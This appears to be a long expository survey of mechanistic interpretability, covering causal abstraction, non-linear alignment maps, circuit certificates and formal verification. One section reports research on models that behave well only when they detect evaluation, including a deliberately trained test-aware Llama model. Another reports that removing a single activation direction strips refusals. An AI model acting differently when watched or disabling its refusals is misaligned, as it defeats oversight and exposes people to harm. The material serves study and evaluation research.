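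The swaps already tested give part of this table, and they show that the second neuron must store more than "not both". If the network starts from 00 and the third neuron is given its activation for 01, the answer must be 1. If the network starts from 01 and the first neuron is given its activation for 00, the answer must be 0. In both cases the first neuron has its activation for 00 and the third has its activation for 01, so the second neuron must account for the different answers, even though "not both" is true of both 00 and 01. This agrees with the list of interpretations, where the second neuron also has separate levels for zero, one and two 1s.

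But most people wouldn't find a table of 64 rows a helpful explanation, and summarising it means choosing which distinctions to keep. Realists can reasonably insist that there is one set of facts about what causes what in the network, but it is harder to see why those facts should have only one good summary. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

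Another response is to add criteria until only one explanation is left. Simplicity is the obvious candidate. In the small example, 12 alignment maps have perfect scores. Preferring the shorter algorithm removes 8 of them, and treating the two notations as one leaves 2. One of these places "at least one" in the first neuron and the other places it in the third, and they are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They ask why anyone should reject a quite different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

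Other proposals require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, or to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. Some researchers also want proof that a circuit gives the right answers over a stated range of inputs. The requirement to account for every part is the most useful here because it rules out both of the remaining maps, each of which ignores a neuron whose activation can change the answer. A better explanation would have to include all three neurons and allow the second to hold more than one bit.

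This demand improves the explanation, but more than one explanation may still pass. Richer variables allow more alignment maps, and each extra map gives a wrong algorithm another chance to get a perfect score. If researchers place no restriction on the map, almost any algorithm can pass.

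## Causal abstraction and the choice of mapping

The choice of alignment map affects whether a proposed algorithm passes an interchange test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task passes if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Unless researchers can justify restricting the map, the pessimist's third premise, that several explanations of one network pass the tests, would then hold in an extreme form.

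### Intervening and translating in either order

Causal abstraction needs a translation, τ, that turns any state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables. Write *N*(*x*, *i*) for the network's state on input *x* after an intervention *i*, and *A*(*x*, *j*) for the algorithm's state on the same input after an intervention *j*. The algorithm abstracts the network if every permitted intervention *j* on the algorithm has a counterpart *i* on the network such that, for every input *x*,

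τ(*N*(*x*, *i*)) = *A*(*x*, *j*).

In words, intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Every state of the algorithm must also be the translation of some state of the network. Sutter and colleagues also require the translation to leave the input unchanged and to take the network's highest-scoring answer as the output.

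The strictest version gives each variable its own neurons. A looser version first applies a reversible function φ (the "map" from here on), which rewrites each layer's activations in new coordinates, and then gives each variable its own coordinates. To swap a variable, a researcher applies φ to the base and donor states, replaces the variable's coordinates in the base with the donor's, applies the inverse of φ, and runs the rest of the network. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

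In a small example, an algorithm reads four bits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It sets *P* to 1 if *a* = *b* and to 0 otherwise, sets *Q* to 1 if *c* = *d* and to 0 otherwise, and answers 1 if *P* = *Q* and 0 otherwise. A network has two hidden activations, *h*₁ = *P* + *Q* and *h*₂ = *P* − *Q*, and outputs 1 − |*h*₂|, which always equals the algorithm's answer.

Let the base be 0001 and the donor 0100. The base has *P* = 1 and *Q* = 0, so its activations are (1, 1). The donor has *P* = 0 and *Q* = 1, so its activations are (1, −1). The answer is 0 for both. If the algorithm takes *P* from the donor and keeps *Q* from the base, both are 0 and the answer becomes 1.

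Replacing the base's *h*₁ with the donor's changes nothing, because both strings have *h*₁ = 1. Replacing *h*₂ gives (1, −1), and the network still outputs 0. Now suppose φ maps the activations to *P* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2 and *Q* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/2. The base becomes (1, 0) and the donor (0, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the donor's gives (0, 0). The inverse of φ maps this to activations of (0, 0), and the network outputs 1, as the algorithm does.

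| Where the map places *P* | Matches in 256 pairs of strings | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 128 | 50% |
| *h*₂ | 128 | 50% |
| (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2 | 256 | 100% |

With two possible answers, guessing would give 50%. A researcher who looked only at single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store *P*.

Nobody knows the right map φ for a real network beforehand. Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, uses gradient descent to adjust φ until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Because φ is fitted to the algorithm's answers, a flexible enough φ can supply a computation that the network doesn't perform.

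### Any algorithm for the task

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues concerns swaps that use only values some input could have produced. It has five assumptions:

- There are countably many possible inputs, which is true of finite texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- From every layer, each possible answer is reachable by some setting of the activations.
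- The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that suits the algorithm, and a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network already gives the right answer to every input.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is a map with perfect interchange accuracy.

The four-bit network above violates the second assumption, because 0001 and 1110 give the same activations, so no map could recover the first bit from them. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights satisfy it with probability 1, if we treat activations as exact real numbers. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network without finding two that gave the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models, because some may be unable to rank certain tokens first, though this seems to be rare.

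A hypothetical larger network illustrates how the proof works. It gives each of the sixteen four-bit strings, numbered 0 to 15, a distinct representation. The rival algorithm stores a copy of the first bit and does the rest of the computation in one final step.

1. Choose new coordinates so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. The string 0011, which is number 3, becomes (3, 3), and 1000, which is number 8, becomes (8, 8). The first coordinate now gives the first bit, because it gives the whole string.
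2. Swap the first coordinate of 0011 for that of 1000. The result is (8, 3), which no ordinary run produces, so whoever builds the map can still choose which activations it stands for.
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer. The first bit of 1000 followed by the last three bits of 0011 makes 1011, and the answer to that is 0.
4. Find activations that no input produces and from which the network answers 0, and let (8, 3) stand for them. Do the same for every other mixed pair, with different activations each time.

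Every swap now gives the algorithm's answer, because the person building the map looked the answer up. The construction never runs out of unused activations, since the inputs are countable and the possible activations form a continuum. For deeper networks, Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer and use the spare coordinate in each layer to record earlier values.

The network contributes very little to this result. It represents different inputs differently and can produce any answer under intervention, while the map contains a table of what the algorithm would do. The theorem is also narrower than "any network, any algorithm" suggests, because its last assumption requires the network to compute the right function already. The only open question is which program the network uses to compute it.

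### Maps for untrained networks

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues searched for maps of three kinds. Identity maps use the neurons as they are. Linear maps can rotate and reflect a layer's activations. Their non-linear maps are reversible neural networks with their own weights.

Their main task is the four-bit task with each bit replaced by a list of four numbers. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units to more than 99% accuracy. With linear maps, scores for the algorithm that stores both equalities dropped substantially in the third layer, which looks like evidence about where the network stores the equalities. With non-linear maps, scores were close to perfect in every layer, so that evidence disappeared. On a network with random weights, the most complex maps still scored over 80%.

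The exception was an algorithm that stores a copy of the first list, on which every kind of map scored about 50%. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1,280,000 it never got above 55%, even on the examples used to train it. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to represent the function that their proof describes. Researchers may therefore fail to find a map in practice even when the theorem guarantees that one exists.

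They also tested Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on the task with Mary and John. The algorithm stores whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to", and uses this to choose a name. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also found less accurate maps for the two smallest models after training, although these models never learn the task.

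An untrained model can pass because, after a swap, the map φ can send the model to activations that happen to produce the right name. Without a swap, applying φ and then its inverse changes nothing, so the model answers as badly as before. Sutter and colleagues leave those ordinary runs out when they calculate interchange accuracy. The theorem requires the network to solve the task, and applying that requirement here would exclude all these cases.

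A harder case is a network that solves the task and runs a known algorithm. Sutter and colleagues built such networks for a task with three equalities, *P*, *Q* and *R*, where the answer is "(*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*)".

The expanded algorithm stores the two bracketed values. The factored algorithm stores *Q* and "*P* or *R*", and outputs 1 if both are true. The researchers trained one network to hold the expanded algorithm's variables in its second layer and another to hold the factored algorithm's, then searched each network for both algorithms.

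| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded | Expanded | about 100% | about 100% |
| Expanded | Factored | about 75% | almost 100% |
| Factored | Factored | about 100% | 100% |
| Factored | Expanded | about 65% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps barely distinguished between the two. But the training had placed the variables in particular neurons, where a linear map is bound to find them. The experiment therefore shows that linear maps work when a network stores its variables linearly, but not that ordinary training produces such networks.

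### The dilemma and the replies to it

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow any map, a perfect score gives no evidence of which algorithm the network runs. Allowing only linear maps makes the score informative, but only if we assume that the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Without that assumption, a low score could mean either that the network runs a different algorithm or that it stores the variables non-linearly.

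The assumption of linearity is doubtful for some variables. Researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models, and numbers arranged along a helix. A linear map can still pick out the plane containing the circle and swap everything in it, but it can't swap the angle while leaving the distance from the centre unchanged. Other researchers have reported recurrent networks that store sequences in a way no linear map captures.

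Researchers could allow non-linear maps but penalise them for complexity. In the largest Pythia model, a map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training, even though the model starts to learn the task only at about step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached that score later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end. The network seems to have gradually taken over computation that the map had been doing. However, it is hard to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers who train probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled it. Any measure of complexity also depends on the language used to describe the map, just as the length of a program does. Reporting the score at several levels of complexity is still much better than reporting one score from one map.

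**Testing on unseen inputs.** A map that contains a lookup table should fail on inputs missing from the table. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer find a map for the untrained model. For the trained model, non-linear maps were still perfect and linear ones did reasonably well. This test is therefore worth running, but the new inputs must be different enough, because the untrained models had passed an easier version with new sentences but familiar names.

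Testing on unseen inputs can show that a map has memorised its answers, but it doesn't help tell the expanded and factored algorithms apart. The test inputs there were new lists of random numbers, and the wrong algorithm still scored almost perfectly. If a network makes *P*, *Q* and *R* available, a map can learn to calculate either algorithm's variables from them, using a rule that also works on new inputs.

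**Evidence for linear encoding.** Researchers could justify restricting the map to linear functions if they had independent grounds for thinking that networks store variables linearly. The architecture gives some reason to think so, because a unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and can therefore read a linearly stored variable in one step. But later layers can also untangle variables stored in other ways, and Sutter and colleagues see no reason in advance to expect linear storage. They note that the linear map's score follows the Pythia model's own performance more closely than the non-linear map's does. They are inclined to count this in favour of linear encoding, but admit that they can't support the intuition with an argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, though, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task.

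This evidence has to come from outside the interchange test, or the argument is circular. The evidence may also hold for one variable but not another, so Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the real ones. The second is a better standard, but it still depends on the choice of map. An algorithm that stores "*P* or *R*" predicts a 0 or a 1, and a map has to specify which activations that value stands for. Under the map in the theorem's construction, every variable already has the right value at every layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what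 they explain, which is another limit on complexity and would count against a map that is mostly a table.

None of these replies is enough alone, but together they exclude the untrained networks and the crudest lookup tables, which were most of what made the result alarming. It is still ambiguous which algorithm a network that solves the task implements when the variables of one candidate are easy to calculate from those of another.

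### Rocks, walls and counterfactuals

Philosophers had a similar argument about physical objects. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, as part of a case against his own earlier view of the mind. A rock, for example, is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its states at four successive moments *r*₁ to *r*₄. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, Even and Odd. If we define Even as "*r*₁ or *r*₃" and Odd as "*r*₂ or *r*₄", the rock has gone through the machine's states in the right order. John Searle gave a more vivid example in 1990, suggesting that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar because some pattern in its molecules has the same structure as the program.

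David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that implementing a program requires more than passing through a matching sequence of states. The system must also support counterfactuals, meaning that if it had been in a different state or received a different input, it would have moved to the state the program specifies. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did, not what it would have done otherwise.

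The parallel with Sutter and colleagues' theorem is close in one respect. Both constructions start with a system whose states are all different and then label those states, and the labelling supplies the computation. Limiting the complexity of the labelling is therefore a natural reply to both.

But Chalmers's reply, which answers the rock example, doesn't answer the theorem. An interchange intervention is a counterfactual test in which researchers put the network in a state it would not otherwise have been in and check what happens next. The map in the proof passes every such test that the theorem covers. Unlike Searle's wall example, though, the theorem fixes the inputs and outputs, so nobody can use it to show that a network that always prints 0 is computing parity.

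Chalmers showed that counterfactuals alone were too weak, because a system with a reliable clock and a dial could satisfy them for any automaton without inputs. He therefore also required each component of a program's state, which usually has several, to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. If the parts are neurons, this would rule out the construction in the theorem, because each new coordinate there depends on the whole layer. But it would also rule out the correct account of the four-bit network, where *P* and *Q* are each spread over both activations. To allow that account, we would have to count a direction in the space of activations as a part, and we would then need a reason not to count more complicated functions of the activations too.

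### Comparing interpretations without stating them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test of whether two networks run the same algorithm. The test doesn't require specifying the algorithm. They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation abstracts the network under some permitted map. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and approximately equivalent if every implementation of one is within a small distance, ε, of some implementation of the other.

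The definition depends on which maps researchers permit. Sun and Toneva, citing Sutter and colleagues, write that if researchers permit every map, every circuit implements every interpretation and the comparison becomes meaningless.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples them:

1. For each of the two models, make variants by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. These should share the original's interpretation.
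2. Measure the distance between two models by how badly a linear function predicts each one's internal states from the other's.
3. Check whether the first model is at least as close to its own variant as to the second model, and score 1 if it is and 0 if not. Do the same for the second model.
4. Repeat, and let *m* be the average of the two scores added together. The congruity is 1 − |*m* − 1|.

If the models share an interpretation, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time, so *m* is about 1 and the congruity is about 1. If they don't, the variant should nearly always be closer, so *m* is near 2 and the congruity is near 0. The formula can mislead when one model's variants are all very similar and the other's vary widely. The first check could then always give 1 and the second always 0, so the congruity would be 1 even though the two checks give opposite results.

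Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on models whose procedures they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers from each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between models with the same procedure and low between models with different ones. It averaged 0.43 among the different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also gave some indication of how much two procedures differed.

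They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with Mary and John. Earlier researchers had found that the two GPT-2 models share one circuit and that Pythia models of different sizes share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work but is weaker evidence than the first experiment. Models in one family also share training data and most of their design, which could make their internal states similar whatever algorithm they run. Two of the Pythia models were more congruent with GPT-2 models than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

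A third experiment compared GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction with its method for naming a word's part of speech. Over all tokens, the congruity was 0.48. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, and no different for articles and prepositions. This hints at which predictions use grammatical information, but it falls well short of showing that GPT-2 runs the same algorithm for both tasks.

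Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate the distance between internal states to the distance between interpretations. Similar states guarantee similar interpretations only if the implementations of each interpretation don't differ too much. The guarantee is weak when an interpretation is so coarse that very different networks implement it.

Congruity removes the need to guess an algorithm, but it keeps the assumption about how networks store information. Sun and Toneva say they chose a linear measure because of the hypothesis that networks represent information linearly. The measure also ignores some differences that an investigator might care about. One of the two linear networks that add a pair of numbers stores both numbers, and the other stores their sum and the second number. A linear function converts either set of states exactly into the other, so the distance between them is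 zero, even though only one network has already done the addition.

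## What finite tests can establish about a mechanism

Many questions about a network don't require a complete explanation of it. An auditor may only want to know whether a model would still refuse dangerous requests when nobody is testing it, or a researcher whether some set of three attention heads is enough to change the model's answer. Such questions can have definite answers even when several circuits or algorithms pass the usual tests. Whether a finite number of tests is enough to find the answer depends on what the investigator observes and on the exact claim.

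### Tests of behaviour alone

Developers mostly judge a model's aims by how it behaves in tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that such tests can't single out one hypothesis about a model's aims if three assumptions hold:

- The evaluators see the model's behaviour in only finitely many situations.
- The model can respond to cues that distinguish tests from ordinary use.
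- At least two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere.

The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, because no test can separate hypotheses that agree on all the tests. The second matters because random sampling would be a good remedy without it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations. If evaluators test it on 300 conversations drawn at random from ordinary use, and it can't tell that they are tests, the chance that they see no misbehaviour is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A model that recognises tests could pass any number of them.

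Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. During tests, guardrails always mark the safe path, but in ordinary use they are present only half the time. One agent consistently avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. The first agent failed 0.009% of the tests and the second failed 0.008%. In ordinary use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second failed 48.381% of the time.

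A second demonstration uses Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. Santos-Grueiro trained it on about 1,500 examples to print a "refuse" label when its instructions said it was being evaluated and a "comply" label when they said it was deployed. The model printed the right label for every new request. The experiment shows that someone can deliberately make such a model with ordinary training methods, but not how often those methods produce one by accident.

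The model had also learned to recognise particular wording rather than tests in general. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model printed the right label in 459 of 2,880 cases and no valid label in about two-thirds of cases. It printed "refuse" 458 times under the reworded test instructions and 501 times under the reworded deployment ones. An evaluator who varied the wording would have seen the behaviour change.

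Behavioural tests can still refute claims, since one harmful answer disproves the claim that a model never gives them. A large set of tests can also put an upper bound on how often a failure occurs under the tested conditions. Evaluators can also remove cues that distinguish tests from ordinary use. Let *I* be the information, in nats (units based on natural logarithms), that all of the model's input carries about whether it is in a test. If tests and ordinary use are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2*I*). For example, a cue that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.02 nats, so the difference is at most about 20 percentage points. Evaluators rarely know every cue that a model can use, which makes *I* hard to estimate.

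In this theorem, a hypothesis about a model's aims specifies its behaviour in every possible situation, so the hypotheses that tests leave open are different functions. The theorem is therefore a version of the pessimist's first premise, that examples do not fix the function. It doesn't cover different aims that would produce the same behaviour everywhere. Santos-Grueiro suggests also recording a model's internal states, which could distinguish models whose outputs match, but doesn't claim that current interpretability methods are good enough for this.

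### The information distance

He and colleagues, who built the two noisy systems that could be told apart only by recording their internal activity, calculate how much evidence a claim about a mechanism needs. A typical claim is that swapping a certain set of heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time. A certificate is a rule for when to stop testing and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever asserting it under this rule must be at most α, however long testing continues.

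The cost depends on the information distance, *D*\*. Let θ be the true mechanism, and let θ′ be any mechanism that would make the claim false. Then

*D*\* = max over *w* of min over θ′ of Σₐ *w*ₐ KL(*P*ₐ(θ) ‖ *P*ₐ(θ′)),

where *a* is a kind of trial, *w*ₐ is the share of trials of that kind, and *P*ₐ gives the probabilities of its results. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount that one trial adds to the logarithm of the odds in favour of θ over θ′. The minimum picks out the false alternative that is hardest to exclude, and the maximum picks the best mix of trials. (Strictly, the minimum includes mechanisms that the false alternatives approach as a limit.)

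To keep the chance of error down to α, the evidence has to reach odds of about 1/α to 1 against even the hardest alternative. Each trial adds *D*\* to the logarithm of those odds on average, so a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least

log(1/α) / *D*\*

trials on average. If α is 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3. A claim with *D*\* = 0.01 then needs about 300 trials, and one with a quarter of that *D*\* needs about 1,200. If *D*\* is 0, more trials don't help, because any valid certificate will assert the claim with probability at most α.

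He and colleagues also prove that an experimenter who initially knows nothing about the mechanism can come close to this minimum when α is very small. At ordinary values of α, the experimenter needs several times as many trials. In one of their trained networks, they tested the claim that some set of at most three units passes the swap test more than 90% of the time. When a set passed 94% of the time, the minimum was 293 trials, and their certificate took a median of 1,280. At a nearby setting of the weights, where the best set passed 92% of the time, the minimum was 1,260 and the certificate took 5,810. Halving the gap between the pass rate and the 90% threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. For a set that passes 90.1% of the time, the certificate took more than 2 million trials.

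### What recordings can and can't separate

In He and colleagues' pair of noisy systems, the outputs match two steps after the input, so *D*\* is 0 when only those outputs are recorded. Recording one interior unit as well raises it to about 0.18 nats per trial, and at that rate it takes about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1. Recording all four units reduces that to about four trials.

The systems match only at that delay. When He and colleagues compared them at other delays, the probabilities differed by up to 0.477 after one step and 0.074 after three. But they prove that for any recurrent network of this kind and any single delay, one can build a network without feedback that gives the same outputs with the same probabilities at that delay. Outputs at a single delay therefore cannot show that such a network has feedback.

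Recording only some of a network's units can also leave the behaviour of the others undetermined, however long the recordings are. Suppose an investigator records three units in a network of five noisy parity units and cannot see the other two. Each hidden unit has a fidelity, which is 0 if it ignores its inputs and 1 if it computes their parity perfectly. The statistics of the recordings depend only on the product of the two hidden fidelities. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same statistics as 0.64 and 0.5, because both products are 0.32. Setting one of the hidden units directly removes this ambiguity.

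### Circuit sizes in equally accurate networks

He and colleagues measure a circuit's size by the fewest parts an experimenter has to swap for the output to follow the donor more than a set share of the time. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, on parity, and all reached perfect accuracy. At a 90% threshold, ten networks needed two units swapped, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

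They also studied GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John, swapping the outputs of attention heads at the last word of the prompt. The original GPT-2 needed three heads at the 90% threshold. Five models of the same design, differing from one another only in random seed, each needed two. At a 95% threshold, three of the five still needed two heads and the other two needed three.

The five models are more alike than the last result suggests. Their best pairs of heads passed between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time, a range that includes the 95% threshold. In four of the models, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, and in the fifth it has one in layer 8 and one in layer 9. The heads' numbers within a layer differ, but that numbering is arbitrary. During the second half of one model's training, its circuit went from two heads to three and back to two as the best pair's pass rate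 moved between 93.7% and 96.3%. The model's accuracy on the task stayed at 98.5% or above. A small change near the threshold can therefore change the circuit's size, so size is a poor measure of how different two networks are.

The number of interventions needed also depends on how far the score is from the threshold. Certifying that two heads were enough at the 90% threshold took a median of 391 interventions in the model whose best pair scored 97.5%, and 72,728 in a model whose best pair scored 90.5%.

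### Finding one circuit and excluding the rest

One example is enough to show that some set of at most three heads suffices, but a search through many sets can find one that scored well by luck. He and colleagues measured this risk on the six GPT-2 models. When the best set's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, accepting any set that scored above the threshold on 100 prompts led to a false claim 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the rate was still 16%.

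Their certificate avoids this by counting evidence about a set only from the moment the search proposes it, and by requiring more evidence for sets proposed later. The *j*-th proposal gets a weight of 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)), so the first gets 1/2 and the tenth gets 1/110. For the tenth proposal, this adds log 110, or about 4.7, to the 3 nats that a single candidate would need. The larger models can have as many as 10²⁶ possible sets, and treating them all equally would add about 60 nats. A better search therefore reduces the evidence needed to certify the claim, but a bad search doesn't make the certified claim more likely to be wrong.

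To certify that no smaller set is enough, an experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. Testing 100 such sets with 300 trials each would take 30,000 trials, but most sets can be ruled out with far fewer. A set that passes at least 90% of the time has at most a 1% chance of failing its first two trials, so two failures there are enough to exclude it at α = 0.05. This threshold doesn't need to be stricter when there are more sets, because the certificate is wrong only if some smaller set is good enough and the tests exclude it.

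Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, illustrates the difference in the work required. It has 336 attention heads, which form 56,280 pairs. The task was to name a country's capital, and the threshold was 90%.

| Claim | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Some set of three heads is enough | 100 |
| No single head is enough | 800 |
| No pair of heads is enough | 114,148 |

Together, the three certificates establish that the circuit's size is exactly three. Each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 15%.

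### Claims registered in advance

He and colleagues could check their certificates for GPT-2 against tables of exact success rates. They had no such tables for the seven newer language models they tested next, which had 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. They used three tasks and tested 16 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot. They then wrote down 14 claims and how much testing they predicted each would need for certification, and tested the claims on freshly drawn prompts.

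Researchers certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Every certified set also passed its threshold on a separate sample of prompts. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time, although they had designed the range to contain it only 80% of the time.

He and his colleagues registered only claims that the pilot already supported, and tested only those they had the resources to test, so the result doesn't mean that 99% of claims about circuits are true. It does show that a pilot can predict which claims will hold and how much testing they will need to be certified. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes also differed on the question about capitals. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion each needed three, though all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

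The same method works for claims about safety. Earlier research found that refusals seem to depend on a single direction in a model's activations, a fixed pattern that can be more or less strongly present. In five models, He and colleagues needed at most 200 queries to certify that removing some direction stops refusals for more than 90% of harmful requests. On a larger set of 572 harmful requests, removing the direction cut the refusal rate from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. But they counted an answer as a refusal only if its opening words contained a standard refusal phrase, so the score can't distinguish a harmful answer from nonsense.

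All these results come from one preprint and await independent replication. He and colleagues ran each live test only once.

### Proofs that cover every input in a region

A certificate based on random prompts allows some failures and applies only to the kind of prompts the experimenter drew. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore requires researchers to state which inputs and interventions a circuit's score averages over, and gives the score a margin of error that stays valid however long testing continues. In tests on GPT-2 and on networks that read handwritten digits, the data did not support some apparent differences between methods.

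Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proof instead of sampling. They make a copy of the network in which everything outside the circuit is held constant. A verifier, which is software that proves statements about networks, then checks whether the copy's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the original's for every input in a region, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel.

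Circuits found in this way were compared with circuits found by checking sampled inputs. The circuits' parts were neurons in the handwritten-digit task and image filters in the other tasks.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average parts: sampled, proved | Average seconds: sampled, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6, 15.8 | 0.31, 612 |
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 16.5, 19.2 | 0.23, 2,971 |
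| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9, 29.6 | 0.11, 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8, 6.8 | 0.01, 180 |

Adding a few parts made the circuits hold throughout the region, though finding them took thousands of times longer. The verifier can also check whether a circuit still works when the values outside it vary over a range instead of staying fixed. Circuits found with fixed values passed this check 33% to 63% of the time.

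Hadad and colleagues also have a way to show that no smaller circuit exists that takes less computation. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts such that every working circuit contains at least one part from each group. If they find three blocking sets and no two share a part, every working circuit must contain at least three parts, so there is no need to test each smaller circuit. The method requires that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, which they prove for certain choices of inputs and outside values.

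These proofs cover every input in their region, however rare, but nothing outside it, whereas the certificates from He and colleagues cover a whole distribution of prompts but allow exceptions. Proofs are also limited to fairly small networks, because verifiers can't yet handle the largest models.

### Networks whose program is known

To find out whether a method gives the right answer, researchers can try it on a network whose program they already know. Hadad and colleagues give a tiny example with two input bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Six nodes compute the following values, and the output is the exclusive-or of all six:

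| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | *x*₂ | *x*₁ | *x*₁ | *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ | *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ | 0 |

Nodes 2 and 3 cancel, as do nodes 4 and 5, so the output is always *x*₂. The smallest circuit is node 1 alone. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 also give the right output, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. A search that removes one node at a time could stop there, although removing nodes 2 and 3 together would leave node 1, which works alone. Nodes 2 and 4 form another circuit, which shares no nodes with the smallest one.

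Sutter and colleagues used larger networks with built-in algorithms to show the weakness of non-linear maps, and Sun and Toneva used such networks to check their congruity measure.

Sometimes it is enough to know whether a particular claim is true, without knowing the whole program. He and colleagues tested a certificate for the claim that at least one of 42 sets of units had a success rate above a threshold. They set every rate exactly at the threshold, which made the claim false. In 50,000 simulated tests, the certificate wrongly asserted the claim 1.4% of the time, below the 5% allowed.

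A method that fails on a network with a known program is unreliable, but one that succeeds may still fail on an ordinary network, which may store its variables in less convenient places. Networks with known programs are also much smaller than the language models researchers most want to understand.

### What a certified circuit leaves unexplained

The three heads that were enough in the original GPT-2 are among those that earlier researchers called S-inhibition heads. These heads steer later heads, called name movers, away from the name that appears twice, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. The name movers help produce the answer, but the three-head circuit leaves them out because they keep running after the swap and respond to the new signal. This is also why three heads can be enough here, while the circuits that Chen and colleagues ran in isolation needed more than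 a thousand connections.

The swap also takes place only at the last word, so it doesn't show how the model works out, earlier in the sentence, that John appears twice. It doesn't show what the three heads' outputs represent either, since an experimenter can replace them without understanding them. The outputs might carry the repeated name itself or its position in the sentence. In the original GPT-2, the swap fails on 9.5% of the prompt pairs, where the model may rely on other heads.

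## What stays opaque when the weights are known

The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody has worked out the answer. A network's weights may likewise determine the answer to a question that nobody can answer in practice. The pessimist's argument relies on different explanations fitting the evidence equally well, and most such explanations found in circuit analysis are redundant or equivalent. But a network could stay opaque even if only one explanation of it were correct. That explanation might take too much computation to find or be too long to understand, or someone might have hidden part of what the network does.

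### Who lacks which knowledge

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all its epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly the steps that matter for knowing whether to trust its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

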